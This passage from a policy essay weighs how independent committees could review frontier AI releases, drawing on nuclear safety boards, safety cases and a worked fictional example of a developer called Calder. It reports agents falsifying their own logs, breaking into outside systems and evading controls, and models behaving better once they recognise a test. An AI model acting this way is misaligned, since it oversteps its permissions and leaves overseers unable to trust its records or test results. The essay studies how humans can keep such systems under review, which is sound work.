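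The hardest trade-off is between making the board a separate legal entity and keeping it inside the company. A separate board can bind the company through a contract, but a company that breaks the contract risks only a legal claim. Employees on an internal board can more easily learn what is happening, but management can disband the board, and its members have less protection if they make unwelcome recommendations.

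Schuett and colleagues' proposal is strongest on appointments. They suggest that a special committee choose the first members and that the board choose their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason. A company should never be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions, a protection that most American federal advisers lack.

The published proposals are weaker on referral. Overseeing releases is only one of six jobs they suggest for a board, so a company could follow their advice and create a board that never reviews a model. They cite Axon, the company that makes Tasers, which announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. If referral had been compulsory, the board could at least have raised its objections before the announcement.

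They also treat publication as one option among several. If the board can bind the company, they suggest that directors could override it by the same voting majority, but don't ask the directors to explain why.

### Who should check the developer's argument?

A committee also needs something definite to review, such as a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving one to the board of a government AGI project, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a company could use one.

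The developer begins with an objective, such as keeping the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. It then argues that the model meets the objective, supplies evidence and states the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes the model is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

In 2024 a developer could usually argue that its model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about Astra and cyberattacks, so a reviewer would have to judge the safeguards. Buhl and colleagues found much less agreement on how to judge safeguards.

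One published proposal would have different people within a company write the safety case, review it and look for flaws in it. An ethics board would be a more independent reviewer than the safety team, but would probably have less time and less practical knowledge of the models. The proposal also suggests adding outsiders, who could supply evidence, answer the reviewer's questions or review the entire case for the company's board. An outsider could also write a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous.

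Their proposal handles referral well. A developer would commit not to deploy its future models until a safety case had passed internal review. It would start drafting the safety case when it planned the training run, and update it after release if, for example, someone found a new way around the safeguards. If the reviewers saw the early drafts, they could object before risky testing began.

The paper's provisions for publication are weaker, because developers would share safety cases with governments but only consider giving the public a redacted version. The paper also doesn't specify who appoints the reviewers or whether executives must answer their objections. It suggests that new review bodies start by giving advice and make decisions later. This seems wise, since a committee that has never reviewed a safety case could easily misuse a veto.

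Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do.

### Who may change what the experts wrote?

Safety cases raise the question of who reviews a company's text. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) addresses how much governments could change the experts' text. The Oxford proposal came four months before the General Assembly created the UN's panel.

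They wanted an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government. The UN Secretary-General would propose the members, and a council of 40 countries would approve them. Four working groups, each chaired by a committee member, would gather evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, its wider impacts, access to AI, and the UN's development goals.

The experts' draft of the annual report would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A single country that disagreed could add a footnote. The experts would aim to include every credible position, so that readers could see where the science was uncertain.

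Morse and colleagues give more detail on subcommittees and publication than the other proposals. Under their proposal, working groups would publish preliminary reports before the expert committee had finished with them, so the public could compare the early and final versions. By contrast, the reactor committee's closed "engagements" with NRC staff leave no comparable record of what changed.

The proposal doesn't require governments to answer the report, and the panel wouldn't review individual models. But a company could adopt the proposal's editing rule and let executives attach a disagreement to their committee's advice without changing the text. The company should probably leave out the two-thirds override, which would let 27 governments rewrite a scientific finding they disliked.

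### What would prove that someone is in control?

A company can write good rules and never use them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want companies to say publicly who inside can stop a model, who outside checks the decision, and what happens if AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They would accept an answer only if it contained four things:

- the name of the person who owns the decision, since a committee or job title isn't enough
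- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or an admission that neither has happened

OpenAI would meet only part of this standard, because outsiders may not learn whether the chief executive or his delegate accepted the risk of a particular model, or who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

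The older committees would also struggle, mainly to show how many decisions their advice changed. The reactor committee can count its letters, and researchers can count how often the FDA follows a committee's vote, but neither count measures this.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose judging independence by who can fire the checkers and who pays their pensions. They take their standard from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. OpenAI's advisory group would fail this test, because the company appoints it and the chief executive receives its advice. The reactor committee would pass only in part, because it is independent of the companies that build reactors, but the agency it advises appoints and employs its members.

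The paper's larger plan goes well beyond an advisory committee. A supervisor inside each company could halt certain actions, such as letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A separate body of five to seven people would judge the companies' public answers and publish each company's reply beside its judgement. Only a majority of the other members could remove someone from this body, and no funder could supply more than 20 percent of its money. For now, the paper proposes only that companies publish their answers, because the supervisor would need a contract and eventually a law.

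Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if companies adopt their ideas. Still, anyone can apply the four requirements without buying a tool.

### "Nobody answers for what a committee decides"

If twelve people support a release, each can say it was the group's view. The usual reply is that the committee should only advise and one named person should decide. The British duty to explain rejected advice strengthens this reply, because those who overrule the experts must put their reasons in writing.

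Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record for every important decision, started before anyone acts on it. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would learn the name of anyone who overrode a warning. The objectors' names would stay with the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

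Naming people has its own risks. The paper mentions surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive who feared blame might similarly choose whatever was easiest to defend. The paper therefore proposes judging how someone made the decision, including whether they answered warnings in writing, and not only the result. Because "the name is decoration" otherwise, it also insists that a review must be able to lead to consequences.

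Adding independent members would not answer this objection, because outsiders can use a group decision to avoid personal responsibility as easily as employees can. A veto could make the problem worse by turning the advisers into decision-makers. If a committee must have a veto, the company should publish each member's vote.

Naming the decision-maker also does little to prevent careless advice. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. Something similar happened at Davis-Besse, where the reviewers relied heavily on each other's accounts. Signed dissents help a little because they put a member's reputation at risk, but a committee also needs to examine some of the evidence itself.

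### "Reactors are too different from AI"

The reactor committee reviews a design that changes slowly and compares it with rules that engineers have refined for decades. An AI committee would have neither advantage. Hatz points out that AI may also change so quickly that a nuclear precedent is no longer the most relevant one by the time researchers finish studying it.

The reactor committee's critics say the committee matters less than it did in 1957, partly because the regulator's staff now know the common designs so well. By the same reasoning, expert advisers should be most useful while a technology is unfamiliar, which weakens the objection that AI lacks settled standards.

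Safety cases also suit an industry without settled rules, according to Buhl and colleagues. A developer can choose its own methods but has to justify them, and regulators can later turn the methods that work into rules. But a weak case may persuade a reviewer who has no fixed standard to apply. Setting the objective before anyone sees the test results would reduce this danger, because the company couldn't change the pass mark afterwards. One proposal in Hatz's review would make AI developers show that certain risks fall below thresholds set beforehand, as modern nuclear regulation does.

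Speed is a more serious problem. The reactor committee's letter on Clinch River came 13 months after the Tennessee Valley Authority submitted its safety analysis, and an AI company might replace its model in that time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to say in advance what that team must finish before the next major step.

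Their example is OpenAI, where engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Publishing the two times would reveal a shortage of reviewers but wouldn't fix it, and the authors accept that a long review can still be bad. Early referral would probably save more time, because reviewers could learn about a model while the company was still building it.

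Unlike a reactor, an AI model might recognise that it is being inspected and behave better until the inspection is over. Buhl and colleagues warn that test results could then become unreliable, and that reviewers may need evidence about how the model works internally. Researchers can't yet supply enough of that evidence. A committee can refuse to accept a safety case without it, but can't produce it by keeping better minutes or appointing more independent members.

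### "The company will choose its friends"

In an article on the White House Accord, Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company required to appoint an independent committee can still look for independent people who tend to agree with it, so excluding employees only partly solves the problem.

Removing the company's control over appointments, dismissals and funding helps more. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use funding as leverage, and prefer indirect funding like that of Meta's Oversight Board. Meta pays into a trust several years ahead, and the trust funds the board, whose budget was $20 million a year when they wrote. But Meta also appoints the trustees. The pooled funding that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would be harder for one company to control, though it requires several companies to join.

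Strict independence can leave a committee short of people who understand the models. Morse and colleagues propose a good compromise that would bar people with current industry ties from the expert committee but allow up to three in each working group. An AI company's committee could similarly let engineers help gather evidence in a subcommittee while outsiders write the advice.

None of these rules can exclude someone who honestly shares the company's outlook or hopes to work there. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a supervisor can join the company, which addresses the hope of a job better than the shared outlook. An outside "risk case" would help with both, because even members friendly to the company would have to answer a competent argument against release. Publishing their answer would make it harder for them to dismiss the argument without good reason.

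Independent members are also little use if the company doesn't consult them, as happened with Axon's board. Choosing members for their outside appeal doesn't solve the problem either. Google shut its AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of the members.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the company's control over membership more than most AI company bodies do, because its trustees elect their own successors. Anthropic could also let the members of a model review committee choose their successors, and have an outside body approve the first members.

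## A worked example: one frontier model before a review committee

Suppose a developer called Calder wants to release a model, Calder 5, in August 2027. The company, the model and the committee are fictional, as are all their dates, test results and workloads. Only figures with a named source are real.

In this example, Calder's board has appointed nine outside experts to a review committee. A scientific academy approved these first nine members, who will choose their own successors. The committee advises the chief executive, who decides whether to release the model, though the board's safety committee can halt a release. Five members make a quorum, and the committee needs five votes to approve a letter. Calder's employees give evidence but don't vote.

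### Seven months from notice to release

| Date (2027) | Step | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Calder gives notice of a large training run, with its purpose, size and containment plan | Head of training |
| February 5 | The committee sends a letter on the plan | Committee chair |
| February 15 | Calder answers the letter | Chief executive |
| February 22 | Training begins | Chief executive |
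| March 8 | Calder submits its test methods and pass marks | Head of testing |
| April 5 | The committee sends a letter on the methods | Committee chair |
| May 3 | Subcommittees see early results from a partly trained copy | Head of testing |
| May 28 | Training ends | Head of training |
| June 1–25 | Calder and outside evaluators run the agreed tests | Each evaluator, for its own results |
| June 28 | Members receive the safety case | Head of testing |
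| July 6–8 | Subcommittees meet, one each day | Nobody; they only report to the full committee |
| July 13–14 | The full committee debates, edits its letter and votes | Nobody yet |
| July 19 | The committee sends its letter, with any added comments | Committee chair and any dissenters |
| July 26 | Calder answers | Chief executive |
| August 2 | Earliest date for the release decision | Chief executive |

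Calder must notify the committee before a training run that will use more computing power than any of its previous runs, or that will train agents that can act on real computers. The committee can't forbid the run, but while the start date is still fairly easy to move, it can tell the chief executive that the test environment looks too weak to hold the agents. Calder also treats internal deployment as a release, so its staff can't use the model for ordinary work before August.

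The committee sees the pass marks in March, before anyone knows the results. If Calder wants to change one in June, it has to ask the committee and explain why.

Members get the safety case only eight days before the first subcommittee meeting. The ACRS rule is four weeks for the reports it reviews, and eight days is realistic only because Calder's members already know the tests. The ACRS bylaws allow it to consider an urgent item at short notice only if its chairman agrees, after consulting the relevant subcommittee's chairman. Calder's charter copies this rule, so the company can't force a hurried vote by sending the evidence late.

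Members should also say when they run out of time. ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025) records that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists urged the reactor committee to tell the commissioners if it lacked time to deliberate on a new design. If Calder's committee did this, the chief executive would have to make a signed decision on whether to go ahead without its advice.

The five days between the vote and the letter are probably the most optimistic part of the timetable. At the meeting Lyman attended, the reactor committee finished its discussion on July 10 and dated its letter on X-energy's methods July 25. A year later, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) also took 15 days. Calder would need paid staff to check the draft for secrets during the meeting. The letter must also include the committee's reasons, because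 minutes can take much longer. The reactor committee's minutes for February 5, 2026 are dated March 17.

After July 26, members have a week to consider whether Calder's answer deals with their points. The reactor committee also reviews replies from the NRC's staff. In July 2025 it accepted one reply and postponed a decision on another, about how a molten salt reactor shuts down, until September. Calder's committee can't wait two months, so anything still in dispute goes to the board's safety committee.

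### What each subcommittee does

Each subcommittee has three members, and two make a quorum. Each member also attends one of the other two meetings to hear evidence outside their own field.

| Subcommittee | Evidence it asks for | Who may attend | What it may not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyber and biology | Test results with safeguards on and off; outsiders' attempts to get past the safeguards; how much the model helps a beginner compared with ordinary web searches | Testing staff, outside evaluators, biologists and security specialists | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable; which customers get access |
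| Model behaviour and loss of human control | Full records of test runs, including failed ones; signs that the model recognised a test; comparisons with Calder 4 | Alignment researchers, outside evaluators; engineers who trained the model, for questions only | Whether weak evidence is good enough for release |
| Security and containment | Maps of the test network; logs that agents can't alter; every incident and near miss; protection against theft of the model | Security staff, outside specialists who try to break in, the head of computing | Whether to leave an incident out of the report; whether paused training may restart |

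Sales staff and anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date stay away from all three. Calder's engineers leave before members discuss what they heard.

In its 2024 guidance, the reactor committee, ACRS, asks whether an applicant has searched widely enough to be confident that it has found the worst possible accident. The misuse subcommittee can likewise ask whether Calder's testers invented new attacks as well as trying the ones they already knew.

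The security subcommittee has to insist on complete records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 of its test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 3 percent chance of including any of them. The subcommittee should therefore ask Calder to search all its records and explain how the search works.

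It also needs logs from a system that the agents can't reach, because agents at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs that July.

Some problems fall under all three subcommittees. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company has shown a dangerous skill, disobeyed its instructions and escaped its containment. The security subcommittee would collect the evidence, and all nine committee members would hear the case together.

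### A monthly meeting and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of model capability. The top model on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

The reactor committee meets about every five weeks on average, but it usually skips August. A company that finished its tests just after an early July meeting would therefore wait about nine weeks for the next one, longer than a typical model keeps the lead. Emche and colleagues (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2023) suggested adding placeholder dates to the reactor committee's calendar. Calder's committee could reserve two days every month and cancel those it doesn't need.

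Formal replies would also need to be much faster. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) 2024 Letter Reports* gives reply dates for three of that year's letters, and those replies took 64, 89 and 187 days. TerraPower's whole permit review took 18 months, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The lead on Epoch's index would change about eleven times in that period.

This index is a better measure of competitive pressure than of a committee's workload, because it covers every developer and a single committee might review only one. How often one company releases models is a better guide to the workload. Epoch AI lists nine Anthropic models released between August 5, 2025 and June 9, 2026, an average of one every five and a half weeks. Two of the gaps were only 12 days.

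### Enough days for ten models a year?

Members of the reactor committee need to give it about 100 days a year and can't be paid for more than 130 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026). If Calder's members also give 100 days and keep 25 of them free for incidents, training and committee business, they have 75 left for reviewing models.

| Work | Days per member, full review (assumed) | Days per member, review of changes only (assumed) |
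|---|---|---|
| Training plan | 2 | 0 |
| Test methods and early results | 4 | 0 |
| Reading the safety case | 5 | 2 |
| Subcommittee meetings | 2 | 1 |
| Full committee meeting | 2 | 1 |
| Added comments and the company's answer | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 5 |

At Anthropic's recent pace, Calder would release about ten models a year. If three were new enough for a full review and seven were updates, each member would need 83 days, eight more than they have.

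Appointing more members wouldn't help, because each new member would still have to read the same papers. The committee could pay everyone for 108 days, which is within the NRC's limit, or let one expert recommend skipping the two least important updates. Skipping them would cut the total to 73 days. Reactor specialists are considering the same remedy, and the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University has studied when the reactor committee might reasonably decline to review an application.

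The number of letters is also a concern. A full review produces three letters and an update produces one, so ten models would need 16. That is below the reactor committee's own estimate of 20 to 40 letters a year, but almost 50% more than the 11 the NRC lists for all of 2024, before an executive order narrowed that committee's work.

A government committee covering three developers at this pace would need 249 days from each member. With 75 days from each member, it could manage four full reviews and two updates a year for the industry. It would have to leave most updates to the companies' own committees or appoint a separate panel for each developer.

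### What early review saves

Under Calder's timetable, five weeks pass between the arrival of the safety case and the earliest release decision. If members didn't see the test methods until June, their four-week review would come at the end and extend this to nine weeks. If they then rejected a test, repeating it would add an assumed three weeks, and a 12-week wait would make it very tempting to ignore the committee.

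Early review can't shorten the tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI systems write software on their own for weeks at a time. A task that long might not fit into Calder's testing period, and the committee's April letter would be the right place to object.

Members can save more time on an update by reviewing only what has changed. The reactor committee screens reports on new methods in a similar way. ACRS's *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026) records that members skipped a report on steel and concrete walls because they had already seen similar designs for three other reactors. They chose to review the first report they had received on chromium-coated fuel cladding.

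The same minutes show a possible weakness. Members had planned to review a reactor accident analysis method that allowed some fuel to fail but didn't model how the damaged fuel would behave afterwards. They dropped the review after talking to the NRC's staff, and expected to raise the question in wider discussions about new fuel rules. This may work, but their chance to question the method now depends on discussions that someone else schedules.

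A harder problem with AI is that training a model for one skill can also change its other behavior. In October, Calder submits Calder 5.1, which it has trained for longer on coding tasks, and marks coding as the only change. When Calder 5 lacked permission to open a file, it stopped and asked in 96 of 100 tests. Calder 5.1 asks in only 71, and in the rest it looks for another way to open the file.

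Nobody at Calder intended this, so nobody listed it as a change. A reactor's engineers can mark every altered page because they made the alterations, but an AI developer often learns what training has changed only by testing the model. Real models can differ more than Calder's, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra did in OpenAI's simulations of the Hugging Face incident. Astra, the newer model, did better, but a review that assumed it would behave like Sol would still have been wrong.

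Calder's charter therefore requires the same behaviour tests for every update, whatever the company says it changed. If any result worsens by more than ten percentage points, as happens with Calder 5.1, the update gets a full review. The tests would miss a new kind of behaviour that they don't measure, so outside evaluators also get two days to try whatever they like.

### What triggers a second review

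A released model can also go back to the committee. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that expires after further training with more than 10 percent of the computing power first used to train the model, or once better tools and prompts have improved it by as much as the developer expected for a year. Calder adopts the 10 percent limit, replaces the other with a simple one-year expiry, and adds four triggers of its own:

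- Calder gives the model new tools, lets it run unattended for longer or opens it to many more users.
- An agent gets around a control, or nearly does.
- Someone finds a reliable way past a safeguard, or Calder weakens one.
- Evidence in the safety case turns out to be wrong.

The chair can start a second review without asking Calder. The company must also list any unsettled points from the last letter when it gives notice of its next training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt", and Calder could easily forget it once everyone was working on Calder 6.

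### Two members dissent on the alignment evidence

In July, the behaviour subcommittee reports that Calder 5 stayed within its instructions in all 4,000 simulated tasks. Seven members vote to recommend release with monitoring. The other two object that in 1,200 of those tasks the model wrote that it might be in a test.

Even a perfect score doesn't rule out thousands of failures a day. If a model passes all *n* independent tests, a standard rule of thumb puts its true failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 4,000 tests, that is one failure in about 1,300 tasks. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 7,500 times a day. Leaving out the 1,200 suspect tests raises that figure to about 10,700. The dissenters also think the model may have recognised other tests without writing it down, and no calculation based on these results can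 show whether it did.

The majority replies that most failures would be harmless and that monitoring would stop many of the others. This position is reasonable, but it makes the release depend on the monitor, so the letter should specify how well the monitor has to work.

Added comments, borrowed from the reactor committee, make sure the chief executive hears the objection, but they don't produce new evidence. The draft for a company therefore lets two dissenters ask for one more test.

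> *Dissent, company version.* A member who disagrees with the committee's letter may attach signed comments within two working days of the vote. Once in each review, two or more members may jointly request one further test that takes no more than ten working days, stating what result would change their minds. The chief executive must have the test done before release or sign a refusal that gives reasons. The committee chair signs the letter and sends it to every director with the unedited comments. The company publishes the letter, the comments and any refusal on the day of release.

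The test could delay Calder 5 by two weeks, and two determined members could delay every model this way. Requiring them to say in advance what would change their minds should discourage objections that no result could satisfy. The chief executive can also refuse the test, so the two members don't have a veto.

For a government committee, the author assumes that it advises the Secretary of Commerce, whose department already runs the federal testing centre.

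> *Dissent, government version.* A member who disagrees with the committee's letter may attach signed comments within two working days of the vote. Once in each review, two or more members may together name one further test and state what result would change their minds. Within five working days, the Secretary must ask the developer or the federal testing centre to run it, or sign a refusal that gives reasons. The committee chair signs the letter. The Secretary publishes the letter, the comments and any refusal within the same five days, and may withhold only what the law protects.

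The government version reaches the public sooner, possibly before the release. But Calder takes part voluntarily, so the Secretary can only ask for the test, whereas the company's chief executive can order it.

### The chief executive rejects a recommendation before launch

The security subcommittee has found that Calder 5's agents can edit the log of their own actions. The full committee recommends that Calder not let agents work unattended on the internet until it fixes this, which will take six weeks. On July 26 the chief executive accepts the recommendation. Two days later a competitor releases a stronger model, and on July 29 she changes her mind. Calder has already announced its launch for August 3.

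Her argument has some merit, since no agent altered the log during testing and six weeks is most of the time a typical model keeps the lead. But the falsified logs at OpenAI show that the danger is real, and Calder would depend on its own logs to find out whether anything had gone wrong.

The draft clause combines the British rule that a nuclear company must explain rejected advice with a short compulsory wait.

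> *Rejected advice, company version.* If the chief executive intends to reject any recommendation or withdraw an earlier acceptance, she must sign a statement of reasons and send it to the review committee and the chair of the board's safety committee. The company may not release the affected part of the model for five working days. In that time the safety committee must meet, hear from the review committee's chair, and either allow or halt the release. The safety committee's chair signs the decision, which records each director's vote. A competitor's release or an announced launch date is not a sufficient reason. The company publishes the recommendation, the reasons and the decision on the day of release.

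The five days end on August 5, so the unattended agents will be delayed by at least two days. The rest of Calder 5 can launch on August 3, because the wait applies only to the part in dispute. Committees should write recommendations that allow this kind of split, because a chief executive who has to choose between a full launch and no launch will find it much harder to accept advice.

The directors may still approve everything she sends them. If they do, the clause at least puts their names on record beside a specific warning, so they can't later claim that nobody told them.

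> *Rejected advice (government version).* The developer's chief executive must send the Secretary a signed statement of reasons at least ten working days before releasing anything the committee has advised against. Before that period ends, the Secretary must sign and publish a decision that accepts the reasons, disagrees but takes no action, or uses a named legal power to delay or restrict the release. If the Secretary's office is vacant, the acting Secretary signs. If the committee lacks a quorum, its remaining members may still send advice, and the Secretary must answer it.

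The last sentence is there to avoid what happened when the Energy Department's nuclear safety board lost its quorum.

A charter can bind the Secretary but not Calder. Either Congress would have to pass a law that imposes the ten-day wait and gives the Secretary a power to act when it ends, or Calder would have to accept the wait in a contract. Without such a law or contract, the chief executive could launch on August 3 and the Secretary could only publish an objection.
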